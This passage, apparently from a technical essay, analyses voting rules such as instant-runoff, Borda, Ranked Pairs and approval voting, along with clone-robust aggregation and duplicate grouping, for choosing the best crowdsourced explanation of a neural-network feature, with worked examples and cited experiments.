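Independence of clones prevents similar explanations from splitting the vote for an idea, but it doesn't ensure that the best wording of that idea wins. In the 12-voter example, instant-runoff elects "banana", although nine voters prefer "bananas". Berker and colleagues show how to correct this for any rule that treats candidates equally. They first apply the rule with each group of clones counted as one candidate, then apply it again within the winning group. Instant-runoff would then elect "bananas" by nine votes to three.

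Ranked Pairs also needs care when margins are tied, which is common when few people vote. The original version accepts any way of breaking these ties, and it isn't independent of clones. A later version is independent of clones, but it breaks ties by following one chosen voter's ballot, which gives that voter extra influence.

### Near-duplicates that aren't quite clones

A single unusual ballot can stop two wordings from being clones. Delemazure therefore asks how much of the protection remains when two candidates are only nearly clones, and measures their closeness in two ways.

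Let $\sigma_i(x)$ be the position of candidate $x$ on voter $i$'s ballot, and let $n$ be the number of voters. Two candidates are $\alpha$-deletion clones if removing a share $\alpha$ of the voters would leave them next to each other on every remaining ballot. The smallest such share is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : |\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)| > 1\,\}\bigr|$$

They are $\beta$-swap clones if an average of $\beta$ swaps of neighboring candidates per ballot would bring them together. The smallest such average is

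$$\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)|-1\bigr)$$

If one voter in ten puts four candidates between "banana" and "bananas" and the rest put none, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. If four voters in ten each put one candidate between the two explanations and the rest put none, both measures are 0.4. Both are zero for perfect clones.

The strong guarantee is that a site could delete either of two near-clones without changing the result. If one of the pair was winning, the one that remains must win. Delemazure proves that no reasonable rule can promise this, using an example with three candidates. With 101 voters, it looks like this:

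| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "plural fruits" | "bananas" | "banana" |
| 50 | "banana" | "bananas" | "plural fruits" |
| 1 | "plural fruits" | "banana" | "bananas" |

"Banana" and "bananas" are perfect clones. "Plural fruits" and "bananas" are next to each other on every ballot but one, so their deletion distance $\alpha$ is about 0.01. The guarantee fails whichever candidate wins:

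- If "plural fruits" wins and the site deletes it, its near-clone "bananas" should win. But "banana" beats "bananas" by 51 to 50.
- If "bananas" wins and the site deletes it, its clone "banana" should win. But "plural fruits" beats "banana" by 51 to 50.
- If "banana" wins and the site deletes it, "bananas" should win. But "plural fruits" beats "bananas" by 51 to 50.

The argument assumes only that the majority decides between two candidates. Adding voters to the two large groups can bring the deletion distance arbitrarily close to zero, so no threshold above zero is safe.

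A site can choose which of two duplicates to delete, so a weaker guarantee would still be useful. It requires only that at least one of the two can be deleted without changing whether the pair wins or which other candidate wins. With three candidates and a single winner, Ranked Pairs and Schulze always meet this condition, and instant-runoff meets it if no more than a third of voters rank the third candidate between the pair. With four or more candidates, Delemazure proves that all three rules can fail it, however close the pair is to being clones.

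His instant-runoff example has 45 voters, only four of whom rank another option between "banana" and "bananas". Each banana wording gets 12 first-place votes, "cherry" gets 11 and "grape" gets 10. "Grape" is eliminated first, and "banana" eventually wins. But if the site deletes either banana wording, two of its ballots go to "grape", which then has 12 votes. "Cherry" is eliminated instead, its 11 ballots go to "grape", and "grape" beats the remaining banana wording by 23 to 22.

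The failure is less common under Ranked Pairs and Schulze than one might expect from the theorem. If there is a Condorcet winner, at least one of the two near-clones is a loser, and deleting a loser leaves the Condorcet winner in place. These two rules can therefore break the weak guarantee only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Small groups ranking similar statements

Delemazure also tested the rules on real ballots. The data closest to a contest between explanations came from an experiment on AI mediation, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements on a topic such as climate change. A language model had written the statements from the group members' opinions, so they were often similar. The data included 2,581 sets of ballots.

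Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of them. Random rankings by five voters would produce clones in only 17.3%, so small numbers explain part of the result but not all of it. The table shows how often the strong guarantee held, meaning that deleting either statement in a pair left the result intact:

| Rule | Perfect clones | Near-clones ($\alpha$ up to 0.2) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 100% | 85% | 62% |
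| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 54% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 48% |

With five voters, the middle column covers pairs that exactly one voter separated. Under rules that are independent of clones, these pairs were 10 to 14 percentage points less likely to affect the result, though about one in six still did. These rules therefore keep an advantage even when one person ranks the candidates unusually. The weak guarantee held for 92% to 96% of these near-clones, depending on the rule.

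Results were similar in other data. In 1,070 local Scottish elections, which had no perfect clones, the strong guarantee held for 94% of near-clone pairs under instant-runoff and Ranked Pairs and 84% under Borda and plurality. In 48 figure skating competitions, it held for every near-clone pair under all four rules because most competitions had a clear winner. Similarly, the choice of rule would probably hardly matter for a feature with one obviously good explanation.

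These percentages measure stability, not accuracy. A statement about climate policy has no activations to check it against, and a rule could consistently elect the wrong explanation whether or not a duplicate is present.

### Incomplete rankings

Ranking takes more work than clicking on a favorite, and many people stop early. The Scottish elections had between 664 and 14,217 voters each, but when Delemazure kept only the ballots that ranked every candidate, between 43 and 2,905 were left. Those voters had three to 14 candidates to rank and presumably cared who won. Visitors to a site about neurons may be less willing to rank every explanation.

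Incomplete ballots bring back vote splitting. If a voter ranks only "bananas" and instant-runoff eliminates it, the ballot doesn't count in later rounds. In the earlier ten-voter contest, the banana wording that survives the first round beats "cherry" on average only if more than a third of the banana voters ranked both wordings. Approval voting had the same threshold and is less work for voters. If everybody ranks only one candidate, instant-runoff gives the same result as plurality, apart from ties.

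### Choosing between two at a time

A site can instead show each voter two explanations and ask which is better. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) says that people find this easier than ranking many answers, which is one reason AI companies collect human feedback on chatbots this way. The site then has to combine the choices of voters who saw different pairs.

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each candidate a strength $r$ and assumes that

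$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and an advantage of one unit gives the stronger candidate a 73% chance. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable, and the strongest candidate wins. The site doesn't have to test every pair. If "banana" beats "cherry" at odds of 2 to 1 and "cherry" beats "grape" at 3 to 1, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that "banana" will beat "grape" at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. But the model can't represent a majority cycle, because it places all candidates on a single scale.

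Near-duplicates affect this method much as they affect Borda. When voters compare every pair equally often, the usual fit ranks candidates by their average win rate, which is essentially a Borda score. Suppose "cherry" beats "grape" 60% of the time and "banana" 55% of the time, while "grape" beats "banana" 70% of the time. "Cherry" has the highest average, 57.5%, and "grape" is second with 55%. If someone adds "bananas", which performs exactly like "banana", the average for "grape" rises to 60% because it now has two opponents it beats often, and the average for "cherry" falls to 56.7%. "Grape" then wins even though "cherry" beats every rival head-to-head.

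Procaccia and colleagues produced this effect with machine-written descriptions of Paris and simulated judges who cared about food, art and romance. Romance scored highest in the original fit, but art scored highest after they added near-duplicates. When they gave similar texts less weight, so that a group of near-duplicates counted about as much as one text, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the scores. They built the example to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-duplicates change a result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) nevertheless proposes resistance to near-duplicates as a first benchmark for these fits.

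### How many comparisons it takes

The number of comparisons needed to find the best explanation depends mostly on how much better it is than the others. Suppose there are five explanations, the best beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the others are equally good. If voters compare each of the ten pairs ten times, the best explanation has the most wins only about 63% of the time. With 50 comparisons per pair, or 500 in all, this rises to about 96%. For a single feature, that is nearly as many judgments as all the votes players cast in the Neuronpedia game's beta period. If the best explanation instead wins 80% of its comparisons, about 30 comparisons in all are enough to identify it roughly 90% of the time.

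Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a general version of this. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and second-best candidates in their chance of beating a randomly chosen candidate. With $m$ candidates and an average of $L$ comparisons per pair, simply counting wins finds the best one with high probability if

$$\Delta \ge 8\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{mL}}$$

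Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons required. The constant 8 is conservative, but no method can avoid the quadrupling. When the constant is below one-seventh, every method provably fails at least one time in seven on some set of candidates. *Partial Recovery for Top-$k$ Ranking* (2020) finds a condition of the same form for the Bradley–Terry fit, where the gap is a difference in strength.

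Counting wins doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. Shah and Wainwright compared counting wins with a more elaborate method based on that model, using questions with known answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes in a text. Each task had 8 to 16 items and 184 to 408 comparisons, of which 17% to 40% were wrong. Counting wins was consistently better at identifying the top quarter of the items. Like judging explanations, these tasks had right answers, but workers could see or hear everything they needed, whereas voters see only a sample of a feature's activations.

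A plain count of wins is less suitable when some candidates face harder opponents than others, which can easily happen when people keep adding explanations. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, built a website for this situation, where participants choose between two ideas and can add their own. New York City used it to collect proposals for a greener city. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, and the list grew from 25 ideas to 269. Participants had written eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

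Two parts of the design would suit a site for explanations. People could answer as many or as few pairs as they liked. Keeping ten responses per person and discarding anyone who gave fewer would have lost about 75% of the data. The site also showed pairs with few votes more often, which helped new ideas catch up. It scored an idea with $w$ wins and $l$ losses as

$$100 \times \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

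so a new idea started at 50 and a single early win couldn't take it to 100. This score ignores the strength of opponents, but it had a correlation of about 0.95 with the results of a full statistical model that accounts for them.

*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that forced choices are less useful when both options deserve the same answer. A vote between "banana" and "bananas" shows which wording the voter prefers but little about the neuron. The New York survey avoided some of these pairs because city staff read each new idea and rejected those they considered duplicates.

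## Grouping near-duplicate explanations before the count

City staff could read every idea in the New York survey because there were only a few hundred. A site with millions of features needs software to find the duplicates. The work has five steps:

1. Choose a test of whether two explanations say the same thing.
2. Apply it to every pair of explanations of a feature.
3. Put explanations that are similar enough into one group.
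4. Count votes for groups, with each person counting at most once per group.
5. Choose one wording from the winning group to display.

### Three tests of sameness

The quickest way to find near-duplicates is to compare their wording. Edit distance counts the character changes needed to turn one phrase into the other, so "banana" and "bananas" are one apart. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases with related meanings usually get similar lists, so it can also match "cats" with "felines". Neither method is reliable for explanations, because one word can change what a short phrase means. For example, "words before 'cat'" and "words after 'cat'" look almost identical but describe different features.

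Another test is whether each explanation implies the other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024) to group a language model's answers to a question by meaning. An explanation is usually a phrase, so the site first has to turn it into a claim, such as "this text contains the word 'cat'". The claim "this text contains the word 'cat' after a color" implies the shorter claim, but not the reverse, so the two explanations stay separate. A language model can make these judgments. Each pair takes two, one in each direction, so five explanations take 20.

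In the third test, a language model reads each explanation and predicts the feature's activations on the same texts, as in simulation scoring, and the site calculates the correlation between the two sets of predictions. Counting the texts on which the predictions agree would be misleading. Two unrelated explanations that each apply to 1% of texts would agree on at least 98% of texts, because neither applies to most of them.

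The correlation is easy to interpret when one explanation is a narrower version of the other. If the predictions are yes or no and both explanations apply to few texts, then

$$r \approx \sqrt{q}$$

where $q$ is the share of the broader explanation's texts that the narrower one also covers. If a color comes before "cat" in a quarter of the texts that contain the word, the correlation between the two cat explanations is about 0.5. It reaches 0.9 only if a color comes first in about 81% of them.

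The tests can disagree:

| Pair | Similar text? | Does each imply the other? | Similar predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'cat'" and "the word 'cat' after a color" | yes | no | no |
| "Roman numerals" and "numbers written with letters like X and V" | not by edit distance | yes | yes |
| "the first word of a sentence" and "a capitalized word after a period" | no | no, because of phrases like "Dr. Smith" | mostly |

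Comparing predictions suits this task best because a feature's activations determine which explanation is right. If two explanations predict nearly the same activations, it matters little which one the site displays. The site also needs only one set of predictions per explanation, which it can reuse for accuracy scores.

The result still depends on the texts, which need to include near misses. In the "stop" example, a small random sample often includes no misleading "stop", so the broad explanation and the correct one would make identical predictions and the site would merge them. A language model can also make different predictions from the same explanation, so the site should run one explanation twice and see how well the predictions match. If the site required closer agreement than that for merging, it would separate even exact copies.

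### Thresholds and chains

Suppose a feature responds to "cat" after a color, and 15 people each vote for one of four explanations. An embedding model gives the following similarities, which are invented for the example:

| Explanation | Votes | "a color followed by 'cat'" | "the word 'cat'" | "pets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "'cat' after a color" | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| "a color followed by 'cat'" | 3 | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
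| "the word 'cat'" | 4 | | | 0.60 |
| "pets" | 5 | | | |

The site groups explanations whose similarity is at or above a threshold, adds up their votes and displays the most popular wording in the winning group. The threshold decides what visitors see:

| Threshold | Winning group | Votes | Displayed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no grouping | "pets" alone | 5 | "pets" |
| 0.9 | both color explanations | 6 | either color explanation |
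| 0.7 | all three "cat" explanations | 10 | "the word 'cat'" |
| 0.6 | all four | 15 | "pets" |

The strict threshold groups the two color explanations, so they no longer split the vote. At 0.7, the site also groups them with an overly broad explanation, which wins within the group because it has more votes than either of them.

The last row is an example of chaining. The site used single linkage, which adds an explanation to a group if it is similar enough to any one member. "Pets" has a similarity of only 0.35 to "'cat' after a color", but it joins the group through "the word 'cat'". Each new explanation can become another link, so popular features are the most prone to chaining.

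Complete linkage prevents chaining by requiring every pair in a group to reach the threshold. At 0.6, it would keep "pets" out, although the site would still display "the word 'cat'". But it can leave an oddly worded paraphrase outside the group where it belongs. Average linkage is a compromise that uses the average similarity between two groups.

A site can set its threshold by asking people to judge a few hundred pairs of explanations as same or different, then choosing the threshold that best reproduces their answers. It should lean toward a strict threshold, because wrongly merging two explanations may hide the better one, and no way of counting the group's votes can recover it. A missed duplicate still splits some votes, but approval voting or a ranked method can reduce the damage.

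### Counting each person once

If each person casts one vote, the site can add up the votes in each group. Adding up approval ballots would count a person more than once if they approved several explanations in the same group. Suppose six voters mark both "banana" and "bananas", and seven others mark "cherry". The banana group has 12 marks but only six supporters, so "cherry" should win.

The correct total for a group $G$ is the number of different people who support at least one of its members:

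$$V(G) = \Bigl|\bigcup_{c \in G} S(c)\Bigr|$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of people who marked candidate $c$. On a ranked ballot, the site can keep each group's highest position and delete its other members. A ballot that reads "bananas", "cherry", "banana" then puts the banana group first and "cherry" second.

Anyone who independently wrote one of the group's explanations can also count as a supporter, but only once, even if they later vote for another wording in the group.

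Counting this way still favors large, loose groups, because each extra member can bring in new supporters. In the earlier contest between "cats" and "animals", 17 of 20 voters marked "animals" and 15 marked "cats". Merging the two would give the group the support of all 20 voters, although neither explanation had that much support alone.

### Choosing the wording

The site must then choose which wording from the winning group to display. Votes for near-duplicates may depend mostly on which wording people saw first, so an accuracy score is a better guide if the scores differ by more than their noise. If they don't, the wordings are about equally accurate and the site can choose the clearest.

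Another option is the most central wording. Braylan and Lease (2020), in *Modeling and Aggregation of Complex Annotations via Annotation Distances*, proposed this for tasks such as translation, in which two people rarely give exactly the same answer. With $n$ answers, the rule gives answer $u$ the score

$$\varepsilon_u = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{v \neq u} d(u,v)$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the distance between two answers, and picks the answer with the lowest score. This generalizes plurality. If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, an answer that $k$ people gave has a score of $(n-k)/(n-1)$, so the most common answer wins.

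In one of their examples, three people translated an Urdu sentence. The two fluent versions were 0.43 apart, and the garbled one was 0.86 from one and 0.88 from the other. The average distances were 0.646 and 0.655 for the fluent versions and 0.867 for the garbled one, so the rule picked a fluent version.

A site could apply the rule directly to all the votes, because it doesn't need groups or a threshold. In the cat example, if each vote counts as a copy of its explanation and distance is one minus similarity, "the word 'cat'" wins with the lowest average distance, 0.26. The color explanations average 0.31 and 0.35, and "pets" averages 0.40. "The word 'cat'" wins because it lies between the other ideas, even though it is wrong and only four people chose it.

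Grouping first gives a better result here. Within the group of three "cat" explanations, "'cat' after a color" is the most central, with an average distance of 0.13, because six of the group's ten votes went to the color explanations. If most of those votes had gone to "the word 'cat'", that wording would have been the most central.

### Experiments with free-text answers

Crowdsourcing researchers have tested several ways of combining free-text answers, though none of these experiments used feature explanations.

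Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Control*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk 134 SAT-style math questions. They avoided near-duplicate answers by instructing workers to enter 5 instead of 5.0 or 10/2. A site could similarly ask for a short noun phrase without an introduction like "words related to".

Their program, LazySusan, modeled the tendency of people to make the same mistake. Suppose workers have given $N$ wrong answers so far, and $f$ of those were the same answer $y$. The model assumes that the next wrong answer will be $y$ with probability

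$$\frac{f}{N+\theta}$$

and a new one with probability $\theta/(N+\theta)$. The smaller $\theta$ is, the more the mistakes cluster.

One question asked for the largest odd factor of 860, which is 215. Four of the first seven workers answered 43, two answered 215 and one answered 5, so a majority vote chose 43. If 215 is correct, five of those answers were wrong, and with $\theta = 1$, the setting in the experiment, the next wrong answer would be 43 with probability 4/6. The agreement on 43 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. LazySusan's records also suggested that the first three workers who answered 43 were relatively inaccurate. It asked for seven more answers, after which 215 led by six to five.

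LazySusan got 99.25% of the questions right, compared with 95.52% for majority voting, with both using about five answers per question. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from modeling shared mistakes, because the program also estimated workers' skill and chose when to ask for more answers.

In simulations of hard questions on which most people made the same mistake, LazySusan's confidence in the wrong answer grew as more answers arrived. This weakness matters when top examples are misleading.

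In a second task, workers estimated the areas of 200 triangles, with five answers for each. Many answers were off by one. A version of the model got 65.5% right and majority voting got 54.1%. Both counted a near miss as a completely different answer, which the distance method avoids.

Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, tested the most central answer on three sets of translations with about ten answers per sentence. The scores measure word overlap with a reference translation, from 0 to 1:

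| Choice of translation | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random worker's | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.166 |
| The most central | 0.263 | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| The best one available | 0.493 | 0.367 | 0.355 |

The most central translation was clearly better than a random one, but it closed only a quarter to a third of the gap between a random translation and the best available. The best translation may be unusual because its writer noticed something others missed. The same could easily happen with explanations, where one careful contributor may be the only person to notice that a color always comes before "cat".

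The measure of distance also mattered. Braylan and colleagues compared two methods that gave more weight to reliable workers. On the third set, the method that measured distance by word overlap scored 0.241, and the one that also used a language model's representations scored 0.282. The gains on the other two sets were smaller.

A site can also ask someone to write a better answer instead of selecting an existing one. Li (2024), in *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, used the same translations and had both crowd workers and language models read all the answers to a question and write a combined version. Both produced better translations than the original workers. Selecting by similarity from a pool of the original and combined answers improved quality further.

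Combining explanations is riskier than combining translations, because the translators were all rendering the same sentence, while two explanations may make incompatible claims. Someone who combines "the word 'cat'" and "'cat' after a color" might write "'cat', especially after a color", which doesn't clearly predict how the feature responds to "cat" without a color. A site should therefore enter a combined explanation as a new candidate and score it like any other. Features that respond to several unrelated things need different treatment, because their explanations may all be partly right.

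### Finding duplicates in the ballots

Software can also look for duplicates using only the votes, since two explanations approved by the same people may express the same idea. *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting* (Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two candidates by the number of voters who approve one but not the other. For a larger group, it uses either the sum of the distances between all pairs or the largest of those distances. Using the largest prevents chaining, as complete linkage does.

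This measure produces false matches when few people approve a candidate. If only one of 20 voters approves "grape" and a different one approves "plum", the distance is just two, although nobody approved both. Delemazure and colleagues suggest considering only candidates whose number of approvals falls within a certain range. A site could also divide the distance by the number of voters who approve at least one of the two candidates. "Grape" and "plum" would then have the maximum distance of 1.

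Dividing the candidates into groups is NP-complete once the rules allow even one disagreement within a group, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. With ranked ballots, *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (2025) gives a fast test of whether enough voters rank a particular set of candidates together. But finding a group of a given size is NP-complete if voters only have to rank its members near each other. Neither hardness result is a serious obstacle for one feature, because there are only 52 ways to divide five explanations into groups and 115,975 ways to divide ten.

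A bigger problem is that explanations ranked next to each other aren't always similar. In the Scottish elections, Delemazure found that when at least 80% of voters ranked two candidates next to each other, the candidates belonged to the same party 99.4% of the time. But 22 of 48 figure skating competitions had perfect clones, meaning skaters who were neighbors on every ballot, mostly because the judges gave very similar rankings. Two skaters could be perfect clones just because they were about equally good. Similarly, if everyone ranks "bananas" first, "fruit" second and "cherry" third, then "bananas" and "fruit" are perfect clones, and merging them could result in showing people the broader one.

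Candidates can also be adjacent on a ballot by chance. Delemazure proves that with $m$ candidates, the average pair is adjacent on $2/m$ of the ballots, whatever the ballots are. So with four explanations, a pair adjacent on half of the ballots is no closer than average. Ballots are best used as a secondary check, to flag pairs that the site should compare by their predictions.

### Giving duplicates less weight

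If texts are grouped only when their similarity reaches a threshold of 0.9, a change in similarity from 0.89 to 0.91 can change the winner. Procaccia and colleagues avoid this by giving each text a weight that falls gradually as other texts get closer to it. They represent every possible text as a point in a space, and a text's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other candidate.

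In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the candidates are at three of its corners. The corner at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate at (0.9, 1) changes the weights as follows:

| Candidate | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

Most of the original's weight moves to the near-duplicate, but their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The method then ranks candidates by their weighted average win rate, in which beating a low-weight candidate counts for less.

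This would fix the earlier contest in which adding "bananas" made "grape" overtake "cherry". If "banana" and "bananas" each count as half an opponent, the original averages return and "cherry" wins again. But the method needs pairwise comparisons. Under plurality, lowering the weight of near-duplicates would make vote splitting worse, because their supporters' votes would count for less.

The method also assumes that people value similar texts about equally. Procaccia and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model in their Paris experiment, which was reasonable for travel descriptions. The same model might place "the word 'cat'" and "'cat' after a color" close together, and both would then lose weight as if they were duplicates. A site could avoid this by measuring the distance between the explanations' predictions instead of their wording.

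Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering the texts first when each appears in few comparisons, so that each cluster has more data. For a site with few votes, clustering might be more useful than the weights.

### Merging at submission, and other ways to lose a good explanation

Johnny Lin suggested that Neuronpedia merge duplicates as they arrived. The server would check for plurals, or perhaps use GPT-4 to check whether a new explanation matched an existing one, and count a match as an upvote for the existing one. This keeps the list short and avoids scoring duplicates. It also makes the result depend on the order of submissions, because the first wording stays on the list and later ones never become candidates.

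Suppose someone submits "the word 'cat'", and the next contributor writes "the word 'cat' after a color". If the site wrongly treats them as duplicates, the second contributor unknowingly votes for the explanation they were trying to correct. The site could prevent this by asking the contributor before it converts their submission into a vote. It should also store the original text, so that it can undo the merge if a later test shows that the two explanations differ.

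Merging also gives people new ways to influence the result. Under single linkage, a contributor could submit "cats and other pets" to join two otherwise separate groups. Under any method, someone could write a slightly wrong version of a popular explanation and recruit a few friends to vote for it. The group would win on everyone's votes, but the friends' votes might decide which wording appears. In the cat example, four votes were enough to put "the word 'cat'" at the head of a group with ten votes.

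The site's operators could also pick the winner by adjusting the threshold after seeing the votes. They should set it in advance, using other features, and publish the groups with every wording in them. A contributor who finds "'cat' after a color" listed as a duplicate of "the word 'cat'" could then object, and a sentence in which "cat" doesn't follow a color would help resolve the dispute.

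## Which rule finds the right explanation

### One election, several winners

Near-duplicates and broad explanations can each mislead a voting rule, and a single invented election is enough to show both. Suppose a feature activates on "cat" after a color. There are four candidates:

- A: "'cat' after a color"
- A′: "a color followed by 'cat'"
- B: "the word 'cat'"
- C: "animals"

A and A′ are both correct. Twenty-one people rank the candidates as follows:

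| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | A′ | B | C |
| 5 | A′ | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | A | A′ | C |
| 2 | C | B | A | A′ |

Eleven voters put a correct explanation first, but plurality elects B with eight votes, to six for A and five for A′. If the site merges A and A′ before the count, the merged explanation wins 11 to 8. Instant-runoff elects A without merging. It first eliminates C, whose two ballots move to B. It then eliminates A′, whose five ballots move to A, and A wins the last round 11 to 10. Borda also elects A, by 46 points to 39. A beats every rival head-to-head, so Kemeny, Ranked Pairs and Schulze elect it too.

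More voters would only make plurality worse. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves a limit on plurality when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If a voter picks the right answer with probability $p_1$ and the wrong one with a higher probability $p_k$, then after $N$ independent votes the right answer wins with probability at most

$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}$$

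In this election, A's share is 6/21 and B's is 8/21, so with 1,000 voters A's chance is at most about 0.1%. A′'s is even lower.

The same 21 people might cast these approval ballots:

| Voters | Candidates approved |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, A′, B |
| 4 | A, A′ |
| 3 | A, B |
| 5 | B |
| 2 | B, C |

B wins by 17 approvals to 14, and merging A and A′ doesn't change that. Dividing each ballot equally among the ideas it approves narrows B's lead to 11 to 9. Seven of the people who prefer a correct explanation also approve B, because every text that activates the feature contains "cat". If the site showed them texts with "cat" and no color, and four of the seven stopped approving B, A would win 14 to 13.

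Borda picks the wrong explanation when the duplicate is of B instead of A. If B′, "any mention of 'cat'", replaces A′ and everyone ranks it just below B, Borda elects B by 50 points to 41. Without B′, it would elect A by 30 to 29. Plurality gets this case right, because nobody ranks B′ first and B keeps all its votes.

| Rule | With A and A′ | No duplicates | With B and B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B, 8–6 | A, 11–8 | A, 11–8 |
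| Approval | B, 17–14 | B, 17–14 | B, 17–14 |
| Instant-runoff | A, 11–10 | A, 11–10 | A, 11–10 |
| Borda | A, 46–39 | A, 30–29 | B, 50–41 |
| Kemeny, Ranked Pairs, Schulze | A | A | A |

(The last approval result assumes that B′ gets fewer approvals than B.)

Plurality can even elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate that loses to every other candidate head-to-head. If nobody had submitted C, its two voters would have put B first, and B would have won with ten votes despite losing to both A and A′ head-to-head. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) notes that Borda is the only rule based on points for position that never elects a Condorcet loser. This guarantee doesn't stop B from winning under Borda in the last column, where B beats B′ and C and so isn't a Condorcet loser.

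A site could also count claims instead of whole explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) does this for explanations of predictive models. Language models break each explanation into separate claims, group the equivalent ones, and keep those that a majority of the explanations support. Of the 21 first choices in the original election, 19 support "the text mentions a cat" and 11 support "a color comes before it." Both claims have a majority, and together they make A. But majority-backed claims can also combine into an explanation that nobody proposed, and the paper doesn't compare its method with other voting rules.

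We assumed in this example that A is correct. If the feature instead activated on every "cat", plurality and approval would pick the right explanation from the same ballots, and most of the ranked methods would pick a wrong one. Which rule to trust depends on the mistakes voters tend to make.

### Best estimates under an error model

An error model makes that dependence precise. The oldest is Condorcet's, from the 18th century. It assumes that the candidates have a true order and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability $p$, above one half. (A voter whose judgments form a cycle starts again.) If a ballot disagrees with the true ranking on $K$ pairs, its probability is proportional to

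$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{K}$$

Multiplying the probabilities of all the ballots adds up their disagreements with a ranking, so the ranking that makes the ballots most probable is the one with the fewest total disagreements. Kemeny's rule chooses this ranking. Peyton Young proved this in 1988, as Mao, Procaccia and Chen recount in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013).

In the original cat election, the ranking A, A′, B, C has 31 disagreements and B, A, A′, C has 33. If $p$ is 0.6, the first ranking makes the ballots 1.5², or 2.25, times as probable as the second. Without A′, the difference is one disagreement and the ratio is 1.5. The extra confidence is spurious because people who prefer A to B also prefer A′ to B for the same reason, but the model counts these as two independent judgments.

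A site that displays one explanation needs the candidate most likely to be best, which isn't always the one at the top of the most likely ranking. The probability that a candidate is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Young showed that when $p$ is very close to one half, so that the ballots are very noisy, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be best.

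When $p$ is near one half, each extra disagreement with the votes lowers a ranking's probability by about the same small amount. The candidate most likely to be best is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, averaged over all rankings that put it first. In those rankings, each pair of other candidates appears equally often in either order, so disagreements over these pairs average to the same total whichever candidate is first. The averages differ only in how many times voters placed something above the first candidate, and that number is lowest for the Borda winner.

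In the contest with B and B′, the most likely best candidate under Condorcet's model depends on how noisy the votes are. It is A if $p$ is above about 0.62 and B if $p$ is lower. All 21 voters prefer B to B′, which shows only that they like one wording better than another, but B gains because the model counts this as strong evidence that B is good. A model with the same $p$ for every pair also fits the votes poorly, since voters were unanimous about B and B′ but split 11 to 10 over A and B.

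Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start from the rule and look for an error model that would justify it. They require voters to be independent and equally reliable. Any rule that awards points for position then has such a model, and a simple one. If position $r$ earns $s_r$ points, the rule is a best estimate of the winner when the chance of finding the correct candidate in position $r$ is proportional to $2^{s_r}$. With four candidates, this gives:

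| Rule | Correct candidate first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Borda | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |

Plurality is therefore a best estimate if a voter who misses the right explanation is as likely to rank it last as second. That condition seems implausible for explanations. In the original election, all eight of B's supporters rank A second, as we would expect if they noticed the cats but missed the colors.

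Instant-runoff has no such model for choosing a winner, though it has one for producing a full ranking. If two independent groups of voters both point to the same candidate as most likely correct, their combined ballots must too, because the probabilities multiply. Instant-runoff can violate this. Adapted to explanations, Conitzer and Sandholm's example has two groups of 13 voters:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | First | Second | Third |
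|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | "cats" | "kittens" | "tigers" |
| 0 | 4 | "cats" | "tigers" | "kittens" |
| 6 | 3 | "kittens" | "cats" | "tigers" |
| 3 | 6 | "tigers" | "cats" | "kittens" |

"Cats" wins in each group by seven votes to six. When the site pools the ballots, "kittens" and "tigers" have nine first-place votes each and "cats" has eight, so instant-runoff eliminates "cats" first.

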